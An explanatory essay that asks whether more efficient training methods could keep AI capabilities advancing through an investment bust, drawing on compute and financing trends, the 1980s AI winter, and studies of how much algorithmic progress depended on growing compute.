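# Could more efficient algorithms keep AI advancing through an investment bust?

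## What a bust would cut and what efficiency could replace

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers process huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model does its tasks well. Researchers measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and call the total for one model its training compute. For more than a decade, developers have steadily raised the training compute of their best models, and the models have become more capable as it rose. Developers have also learned to get more out of each operation through better model designs, training procedures and data. If investors stopped paying for more compute, AI progress would have to depend on those improvements.

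### Training compute and algorithmic progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, defines algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, such as a certain score on a test. Epoch AI concedes that the name is slightly inaccurate, because much of the saving may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Examples of algorithmic progress include the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

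The size of an improvement is its compute-efficiency gain: how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Suppose a developer can afford 100 units of training compute and its researchers find a method with a gain of 3×. They can match their old model with about 33 units and save the rest. Or they can spend all 100 and get a model that the old method would have reached only with 300. That 300 is the effective compute. As a formula,

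E = C × A

where C is training compute, A is the compute-efficiency gain over some fixed reference method, and E is effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, a year in which C grows fivefold and A threefold raises E fifteenfold.

The formula assumes that a method that saves two thirds of the compute in a small training run also saves two thirds in a large one, but some methods save a larger share in larger runs. Test scores are also an imperfect measure of capability, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, which makes A look larger than it is.

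### How fast compute has grown and who pays for it

C is much easier to measure than A. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable at any given time) has grown about 5× a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. It gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year, and lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The error bars on published estimates for A range from 1.1× to 300× a year.

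Recent growth in training compute is less certain than the long-term trend. Leading developers no longer publish the figures, and Josh You warns in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed frontier models are thin after early 2025. Epoch also says in its essay on software progress that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Fivefold growth a year is therefore a fair description of 2020 to 2025, but the current pace may well be lower.

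A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run uses, and the run's duration. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that analysts also use as a unit of computing capacity, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand H100s running for two months at 30% of full speed deliver a little over 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Developers have increased the chip count, chip speed and duration, but duration has little room left to grow. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 and has supplied about a third of all scaling since 2018, but that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027.

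Most of the growth in C comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of training growing 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar growing about 1.49× a year. Together these imply that C grows 5.2× a year, close to the observed fivefold growth, though the match is only rough because the figures cover different periods. With a flat budget, cheaper chips alone would raise training compute by roughly half each year.

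Until recently the largest cloud companies could pay for new chips and data centers out of their own earnings, but their capital expenditure (capex) has outgrown those earnings. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle and found capex growing about 70% a year, against 23% for the cash their operations generate. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, looked at the same companies with SpaceX (which now includes xAI) in place of Oracle, and reported that in that quarter all but Microsoft spent more on capex than their operations brought in.

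OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips and pay for them with revenue and investors' money. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion in August, three times the rate a year earlier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and that spending has been growing about 4× a year.

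Lenders cover much of what is left. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one $34.5 billion deal. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys racks of Google's TPU chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to service the debt. Broadcom, a supplier that gains from each rack installed, has agreed to absorb part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages, as the racks arrive.

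### What a bust would stop

A bust, meaning a sharp and lasting fall in AI investment, would mean fewer new chips and buildings. Owners of chips already installed would still have good reason to run them as long as the chips earned more than they cost to power and maintain. The chips could keep running even after a default. If Anthropic stopped paying under the deal above, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and someone else would use them.

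Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier. About 13 million of the 20 million were therefore sold in 2025 alone. If sales had then stopped, the stock would have stayed at 20 million. If sales had continued at their 2025 level, it would have grown by about two thirds in 2026 and about 40% in 2027.

A bust's effect would also be delayed, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Data centers started in 2026 will open in 2027 or 2028 if their owners find the money to finish them.

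A single developer is more exposed to a bust than the world as a whole. If its revenue or its backers fail, a developer that rents its chips can lose them within the term of a contract, while the chips go on running for another customer. But a developer that stayed solvent might pick up capacity that others gave up, since OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half. Even if its stock of chips stopped growing, it could also enlarge its training runs for a while by moving chips from other work to training.

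### The share-price fall of autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply between October and December 2026. On 30 October, at the end of a week of quarterly results, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 2.9%. On 5 November the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, dropped 4.4%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked that drop to the US midterm elections, in which voters had backed limits on data centers. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked it to investors' fear that the building boom would end early. By 25 November, the Nasdaq 100 had briefly fallen 20% below its record close (Reuters, *Nasdaq sinks about 4%*, 2026).

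Another drop followed on 4 December, when Nvidia lost 7.8% on a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), investors had also learned that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter.

None of this is a bust yet. A fall in share prices doesn't remove any chips from data centers, but it reduces investment indirectly, because a company with cheaper shares and nervous lenders pays more to raise money. Two years ago that would hardly have mattered to Amazon or Alphabet, which could fund their data centers with their own cash. It matters now because their spending on data centers has outgrown that cash.

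The largest companies had not changed their spending plans when they last reported. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts their combined guidance for 2026 at as much as $828 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, while Alphabet may spend up to $205 billion, Meta $145 billion and SpaceX $88 billion. Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, noted that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had each signalled that their spending would continue even as their investors grew uneasy. Financing was also still available. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, counted $40 billion of new debt for SpaceX, a $25 billion bond sale by Microsoft and a plan by Meta to raise $95 billion in equity, all in the last week of October.

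By contrast, borrowing costs have soared for neoclouds, weaker companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose main business is renting out AI chips. Bloomberg Intelligence now expects neoclouds to invest about $755 billion from 2027 to 2030, down from its previous forecast of $1.27 trillion, according to CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026), a Chinese news item of 7 December. It cut its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. A shortage of customers does not seem to be the cause, since Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, found firms that rent out chips reporting buyers lined up for years.

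These are analysts' forecasts, not company decisions, and even the lowered ones have spending growing in 2027 and 2028. The companies' own guidance is reassuring, but it dates from late October, before the worst of the decline, and covers a year that was nearly over. A bust would show first in their 2027 budgets.

### Slower growth, a freeze or a cut

A bust could slow the growth of compute, freeze compute at its present level, with developers buying just enough to replace what breaks, or leave developers with less to train with than before. The efficiency gains needed to compensate would differ greatly among these cases. The table works through one example of each. It assumes that A triples every year regardless of C, a figure chosen only to simplify the arithmetic.

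| Scenario | C after one year | E after one year | Time for E to grow 15× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 5× | 15× | 1 year |
| Slower growth | 2× | 6× | 1.5 years |
| Freeze | 1× | 3× | 2.5 years |
| Cut to a tenth, then flat | 0.1× | 0.3× | 4.6 years |

Compute growth will probably slow even without a bust. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will soon have taken up most of the world's spare capacity. After that, growth of 4× a year would require the whole industry to more than double its capex annually. Wall Street does not expect that. The projection Ma cites has the five big cloud companies spending about $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, and flat spending buys more compute each year only as chips improve.

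Under the cut, unlike in the other two cases, a developer that trained a new model from scratch with a tenth of the compute and a threefold gain in efficiency would end up with a worse model than it already had. The old models would still exist, so capability would stay roughly flat rather than fall for about two years, until A had risen tenfold and made up the loss.

The table assumes that A grows at the same rate in every row, which is doubtful. Researchers find better methods largely by testing them, which also takes chips. With less of this experiment compute, they would run fewer or smaller tests and might find less. Some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, save more in larger runs. If much of the past growth in A came from using a few of these in ever larger runs, then some of that growth was really due to growth in C and would end when C stopped growing. However, better data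 can raise A without a larger training run, and scarce compute might push researchers to pursue savings they had neglected while chips were plentiful.

In the example, A would have to grow 15× a year instead of 3× to make up for the whole loss in a freeze, and hardly anyone expects that. The open question is whether A would keep growing at its old pace once C stopped growing, and if not, how much it would slow.

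## The AI winter and the claim that scarcity breeds efficiency

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argued in a December 2025 *New York Times* essay that losing investment could speed up efficiency gains. As funding dries up, he argued, companies will have to build models that do more with fewer chips and less power. *Why A Bursting Bubble Would Make AI More Effective, Productive* (Low, 2025) quotes the essay at length.

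Most of Frey's precedents come from outside AI. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, American businesses developed more efficient engines and better-insulated homes. In 1927 the Mississippi flooded cotton country, and up to four fifths of the families in some counties left. Landlords there turned to tractors and mechanised faster than those in neighbouring counties. Frey also cites the AI bust of the late 1980s, which he credits with pushing researchers toward models that learn from examples, and DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that trained strong models despite US limits on chip exports.

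The essay is only partly about compute efficiency. Frey also considers today's language models a limited technology and hopes that scarcity would turn the field toward something better, such as models that keep learning while they run. The AI winter, the slump after the 1980s boom, is better evidence for the hope of a change in direction than for the claim about efficiency.

### Why a scarce input can attract invention

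The idea that scarcity breeds efficiency goes back to the economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention". When one input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) reviews how later historians applied this idea. H. J. Habakkuk held that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the 19th century because American labour was scarce. Robert Allen explained the Industrial Revolution similarly. The spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where there was less to gain from saving labour.

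But scarcity also shrinks the market for an invention. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed technical change*, distinguishes a price effect, which draws inventors toward scarce inputs, from a market-size effect, which draws them toward abundant ones. The strength of each effect depends on how easily producers can swap one input for another. In AI, the market-size effect means a method that saves 10% of compute is worth far more to a developer with a million chips than to one with a thousand.

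The 2010 paper gives an exact condition. Let output Y depend on labour L and on the level of technology θ. Scarce labour encourages better technology if a rise in θ lowers the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker:

∂²Y/∂L∂θ < 0

Scarce labour discourages better technology if that technology raises the marginal product of labour. Machines that take over workers' tasks tend to lower it, but in most standard models of economic growth technology raises it, so those models predict that scarcity slows technical advance.

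The same condition works for AI, with compute C in place of labour and the compute-efficiency gain A in place of technology. Suppose that the value V of a model depends only on its effective compute, E = C × A. Then

∂²V/∂C∂A = V′(E) + E·V″(E)

This is negative, as Frey's argument requires, when each doubling of effective compute is worth less than the one before. A method that doubles efficiency gives any developer one doubling of effective compute. A developer that has lost most of its chips starts from less effective compute, so if doublings lose value as models improve, the method is worth more to that developer than it was before the loss. If doublings instead gain value, perhaps because models are close to replacing whole jobs, losing chips weakens the incentive to find the method.

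Even where the incentive is stronger, the industry may not be better off. Acemoglu shows that if competitive firms already choose the technology with the highest output net of its cost, a small shift forced by scarcity cannot raise net output. Frey's hope can therefore be realized only if developers passed up worthwhile savings while chips were plentiful. They may have done so, because a developer gets only part of the benefit of finding a method that its rivals copy.

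A bust also differs from the shocks in Frey's best examples. The flood took away the planters' workers but left the demand for cotton intact, and export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to chips, not its funds. A bust would leave developers with less money, and with fewer buyers, chips might well become cheaper to rent. By Hicks's reasoning, developers would then try to save on whatever had stayed expensive, perhaps researchers' salaries. A developer short of cash would still have to economise, but on everything, including research into better methods.

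### What the AI winter cut

The boom of the 1980s rested on expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of if-then rules. Specialists called knowledge engineers wrote the rules after interviewing human experts. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985. The best-known system, XCON, checked customers' computer orders for the manufacturer DEC, which claimed that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year.

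But the rules needed constant upkeep. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh recounts that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. Sales slumped and startups failed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had put AI at the centre of a large programme called Strategic Computing in 1983. It abandoned the programme's flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later shifted its computer research toward high-performance computing.

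The change reached universities more slowly. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, a companion column in Communications of the ACM, that grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. But he found no evidence that established AI professors left the field in large numbers.

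Computing power kept getting cheaper throughout the AI winter. The Lisp machine, an expensive workstation with hardware specialised for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, fell out of use during this period. Senator explains that general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo overtook it at far lower cost because they had many more customers. So although AI researchers lost funding, they could use better computers paid for by other people's purchases.

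A bust today would affect that source of progress. AI developers and the cloud companies that serve them are now the main buyers of the fastest chips, so a collapse in their spending would weaken the demand that pays for the next generation.

### Which methods advanced, and who paid

Developers still train neural networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each number in a network of many layers contributed to an error and adjusts that number accordingly. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known with an article in *Nature* in 1986, the year conference attendance peaked. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton soon left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence. Mainstream AI had largely written off neural networks by 1986, and a standard 1983 textbook dismissed them in two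 sentences.

Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, matured at Bell Labs, AT&T's corporate research laboratory. Bell Labs began work on recognising handwritten digits in the mid-1980s with data from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. It also designed special chips for the networks. In 1996 its technology went into commercial machines for reading checks.

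Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a better candidate for a product of the winter. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published this kind of network, which can retain information across a long sequence of words or sounds. Large technology companies widely adopted it only in the 2010s, and the transformer later displaced it in language models.

Speech recognition has the best-documented funding. In the 1970s IBM wanted new uses for its powerful mainframes, and a group there set out to recognise speech statistically, by calculating which words were likely to follow others. Its training data included 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. DARPA ended its own speech programme after five years in a dispute over whether the results met the targets, but IBM continued its work. According to the National Research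 Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984 and maintained it into the late 1990s, through the worst of the AI winter.

Speech researchers therefore had a corporate patron when the government lost interest, and government money when investors lost interest. But their computers were too slow. By 1984 IBM could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence.

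The founders of Dragon Systems, James and Janet Baker, had begun similar work at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s. Their company supported itself with custom projects, simpler products and, from 1986, DARPA contracts. Late in 1993 the Bakers realised that desktop computers would soon be able to handle naturally spoken sentences, and set up a team to build a product that used this ability. It went on sale in 1997, more than two decades after they began their research.

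### Did scarcity cause the advances?

The dates are evidence against Frey's claim. IBM's speech work, backpropagation, the Bell Labs networks and Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks all began before the winter. Pearl found a systematic way for AI programs to reason with probabilities and described it in a 1988 book. This research continued through the bust but began too early to have been caused by it.

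The new methods did not save compute either, since statistical speech recognition and neural networks needed far more data and machine time than hand-written rules. They saved on human expertise, which had become expensive during the boom because companies had to hire knowledge engineers and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Learning from data replaced some of that labour with computation, which was getting cheaper every year. This is much like the induced innovation Hicks described, with compute as the cheap input. If compute became the expensive input, the same logic would favour research into using less of it, but the winter offers little evidence of how well that research would go.

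Frey's claim about the field's change of direction has better support. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. Two general conferences dominated AI in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers had spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. A textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, paid special attention to probabilistic methods and gave neural networks their own chapter. Some of the other ideas that flourished, such as artificial life (the study of self-reproducing programs), later faded. A field that tries more approaches will also back more failures, but trying them may still be worthwhile.

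Frey also credits the slowdown with making progress easier to measure. In speech recognition, however, regular measurement came with funding. After the quarrel over its first speech programme, DARPA agreed careful test criteria with the researchers it funded from 1984 on, and held annual evaluations. Successful techniques spread quickly as a result. The National Research Council adds that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried, which would have reduced the variety that Frey admires.

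A fairer test would compare countries that had a winter with countries that did not. South Korea would be a candidate, since its AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether more money would have brought the same methods sooner or gone to more expert systems.

In any case, neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students took a few months to match a speech system that Microsoft had been developing for more than a decade. Three years later, and 26 years after the *Nature* article, Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained with backpropagation. They ran it on graphics processors, a cheap source of parallel computing that chipmakers had developed largely for video games.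 Researchers had improved their networks a good deal in the meantime, but the central method had needed more data and cheap compute to succeed. If today's researchers have ideas that also need more compute, a bust that stopped its growth could delay those too.

### Why rich developers also pursue efficiency

The last decade of AI does not fit Frey's argument, which suggests that developers with plenty of money have little reason to save compute. Epoch AI pointed out in an essay written soon after DeepSeek's models drew wide attention that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold over the deep-learning era.

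The essay gives two reasons why the trends go together. Better methods raise the performance a developer can expect from its largest training run, which makes the run more attractive to fund. They also make AI services cheaper, and where these services can replace other inputs, such as human labour, customers may buy so much more that total spending rises. Some techniques do less to advance the frontier, such as distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and mainly helps other developers catch up. But a method that still works at the largest scale is worth most to the developer with the most chips, which is another example of Acemoglu's market-size effect.

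This shows that efficiency can improve quickly without scarcity, but not how fast it would improve if spending fell, because spending rose throughout the period. Epoch AI also concedes that the pattern could end. Spending on computing infrastructure grew to about 1% of US GDP by 2000, then shrank relative to the economy after the dot-com crash, though computers kept getting cheaper. If demand for AI became saturated in the same way, a method that halved the compute for a task would mostly halve spending on that task.

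With saturation, doublings of effective compute also lose value, so scarcity gives developers a stronger motive to save. Epoch AI and Frey disagree mostly about the value of better AI. Frey calls the results of the current approach limited and mediocre, while Epoch AI, in its essay, expects further scaling to produce systems that can do most remote work. If Epoch AI is right, a bust would leave developers with fewer chips and less incentive to improve efficiency.

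They might also lose researchers. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter argued that investment drives growth in both compute and the number of people joining the field, so a bust would slow algorithmic progress too. Todd replied that past investment had already locked in some growth in compute, and the reader accepted that this made a downward spiral less likely. But Todd's reply applies less to researchers than to chips, because a company can freeze hiring at once. The AI winter cut openings for students and postdocs, which suggests that the damage could last even if senior researchers stayed.

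Those who stayed might work on something else. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue that existing models are already capable enough for almost all normal business uses, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend so much on training because each fears falling behind the other. With data centers harder to build, both could train less and use more of their compute for inference (running finished models for customers), which brings in the revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus would welcome this, but they doubt inference is a safe business, because companies are already moving to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and sending each task to the cheapest model that can handle it.

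Such customers would certainly push developers to make models cheaper to run. Some of the savings would carry over to training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers. But much of the work of fitting AI into a company's software and routines doesn't reduce the compute needed for a more capable model. Expert systems stayed in use for a long time through this kind of work. Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products, and businesses kept using it under other names, while the next big advances in AI came from neural networks.

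## From LSTMs to transformers: how much progress needed more compute

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. During those years developers switched from LSTMs to transformers and changed much else about how they train models. But training compute was also growing severalfold a year, and some of the efficiency gain may have depended on that growth. If so, an investment bust would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute.

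### Measuring the gain

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a test score and track how quickly the least compute used to reach it falls from year to year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applies this method to a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, after correcting for lucky guesses. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach that score fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

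So the choice of models can change the answer more than a hundredfold. In a more extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Researchers can draw on more data by fitting one equation to many models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score S and assumed that

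S = k · ln C + b

Here k is how strongly the score responds to training compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. On average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. To raise S by as much through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply C by

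e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A grew about 6× a year. But this estimate uses only four models from each generation of Llama, and it depends heavily on which generation is used to set k. Llama 2 gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

The 2024 paper used a different equation and counted only pretraining. Epoch AI lists its result as 3× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 64×. The equation assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower.

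Epoch AI's best guess, from February 2026, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. This is higher than most published estimates partly because it includes post-training, which they capture badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower range of 2× to 6× a year, from a 2024 study.

All these estimates are uncertain because outsiders often have to guess a model's training compute, and because most tests become too easy within a year or two, leaving few long series of comparable scores. A simple comparison gives the estimates some support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, an older version of the same exam. From this, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2× to 5× a year. A severalfold gain each year is therefore a reasonable summary of what developers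 achieved while compute was growing, though the evidence can't support any particular number.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress would be a poor guide to a bust if the gains came from methods that save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Neither fitted equation allows for this, and Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test for it.

### Testing the inventions one by one

An efficiency gain of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with how the models changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a gain of about a million-fold between them. Yet both are transformers, and Epoch AI finds it hard to see how the differences in their design could account for that much.

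Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing factor with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to predict text as well as the original.

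Most of the differences were small. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing where in the network normalization happens, a step that keeps the network's internal numbers within a steady range. A newer optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters, gave 1.67×, and a newer way of marking word order gave 1.44×. A different activation function, the curve that each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave only 1.17×. Changing how the size of the parameter adjustments varied during training made less than 5% difference.

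The gains also overlapped. The individual gains from four of the changes multiply to 3.55×, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the resulting "retro" transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, and a tester would then give the modern engine too much credit.

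Gundlach and colleagues found that even the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer reduced the compute needed at this scale by only about 6× to 8×, depending on how they read the training curves. Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models, including better datasets and mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. They estimated from other published work that these added less than another 10×. The combined gain is less than 100×, compared with the 22,000× they were trying to explain.

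### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers in eight sizes and compared how quickly each improved with compute. In the first version of their paper, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from about 6× in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× in runs that Epoch AI reads as about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The gain grows because the two designs improve at different rates. In both, the prediction error falls toward a floor that no model can get below, and the part above the floor shrinks as a power of compute:

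LSTM error = a · C^(−p)

transformer error = b · C^(−q)

where a and b are constants. To find the transformer's gain, set the two errors equal, solve for the compute that the LSTM needs, and divide by the compute C that the transformer used. The result is

A(C) = constant × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the gain is the same in every run. If q is larger, as in these experiments, the gain rises with C for as long as the power laws hold. In the first version of the paper, training compute grows 4.2× a year, its historical rate, so the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows 63% a year. At that rate, the gain slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

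By contrast, the retro transformer improved with compute at nearly the same rate as the modern one. So the changes since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested seem to save about the same share of compute in runs of any size.

Even if researchers had stopped work in 2017, after inventing the transformer, and developers had simply trained larger and larger transformers since, efficiency would still have risen 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, though it would not have risen at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

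The other scale-dependent innovation was a correction to how developers split compute between model size and training data. With a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a widely used rule that put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla after their model. Kaplan's group reached the wrong rule partly because its experiments were small.

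Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much this mistake mattered by assuming that Chinchilla's rule is correct and working out how much worse a model built to Kaplan's rule would do. Near the scale that Kaplan had tested, the two rules give almost the same result. At the scale of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP on the paper's trend, switching to Chinchilla's rule gave a 3.7× efficiency gain. At the 2025 scale, the gain was nearly 10×. If compute had stayed at its early level, correcting the mistake would have helped little.

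In the version of their paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930×. Their latest version, dated 11 November 2026, lowers it to 3,360×, the product of 352× from the transformer, 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6× from everything else. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent innovations account for almost 90% of the total in both versions.

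The latest total works out to about 2.1× a year, clearly less than the 3× in the 2024 paper. The difference may be due to better data and many small, untested improvements, or to error. Under other plausible assumptions, the latest version gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, a range that includes the 22,000× it was meant to explain.

The range is wide because the experiments were small. The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the conclusions concern runs of more than 10²² FLOP, about five orders of magnitude larger. A slight error in either exponent becomes a large error when extrapolated that far. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers, while hardly anyone has tried to do the same for LSTMs, so a well-tuned large LSTM might lag less than the curves imply. Similarly, researchers long believed that an older kind of optimizer could not train transformers well,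 until others found settings that made it perform nearly as well as the newer kind.

The transformer's gain can be partly checked at the scale of 2017, which requires much less extrapolation. The first version of the paper puts the gain there at about 91×. The 2024 paper, which used published results and ran no experiments, had estimated 60×, and another group had estimated 20× to 50×. By all three estimates, the transformer was a far larger advance than anything in the ablations. It is much less certain how much the gain had grown by 2023.

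### If compute had stopped growing in 2017

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares two totals from Gundlach and colleagues. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400× from 2017 to 2025, or about 3.5× a year. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly the scale of a leading run in 2017, the same inventions would have raised efficiency only 155×, or about 1.9× a year.

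On these figures, if compute had been frozen, A would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. With C constant, effective compute would also have grown only 1.9× a year. It actually grew about 15× a year, the product of 3.5× growth in A and 4.2× growth in training compute.

Even 1.9× a year is a generous estimate, because most of the 155× gain comes from the transformer. Improvements that do not depend on scale contribute about 2.6× over the eight years. The remaining factor of about 60 comes almost entirely from the transformer, since the Chinchilla correction adds little at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Without the transformer, a field with frozen compute would have gained about 13% a year.

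Both totals come from the first version of the paper. The latest version halves the transformer's gain at 2023 scale, which would probably cut the 21,400× figure by at least half and narrow the gap between the two cases. Most of the gain would still come from one invention.

The effect of a bust today would depend on how much developers could improve on today's transformers. They would keep the transformer's advantage over LSTMs if compute stopped growing, but they already have that advantage. To improve further, they would need better methods that work in training runs of the size they can already afford. If the next eight years brought only small refinements like those in the ablations, the gain would be slight. Another invention as good as the transformer would add more than all of those refinements combined, but nobody can say when it might come.

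Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how severe the dependence on scale could be in an extreme case. Suppose that, in suitable units, effective compute is not C × A but

E = C × min(A, C)

Better methods now help only while A is smaller than C. Once A catches up, further research adds nothing until someone buys more chips, so after a freeze, progress would continue for a while and then stop. Nobody has shown that AI works this way, but Cunningham and colleagues think the ordinary formula, in which gains are equally large at every scale, has been refuted.

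They also suggest a more hopeful reading of the same history. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected large runs. While compute was growing severalfold a year, they had little reason to look for designs that did better at a fixed size but had no advantage in the next, larger run. If compute stopped growing, such designs would be worth looking for, which would be induced innovation of the kind Hicks described. This is still a conjecture, and it can't be tested on a history in which compute always grew.

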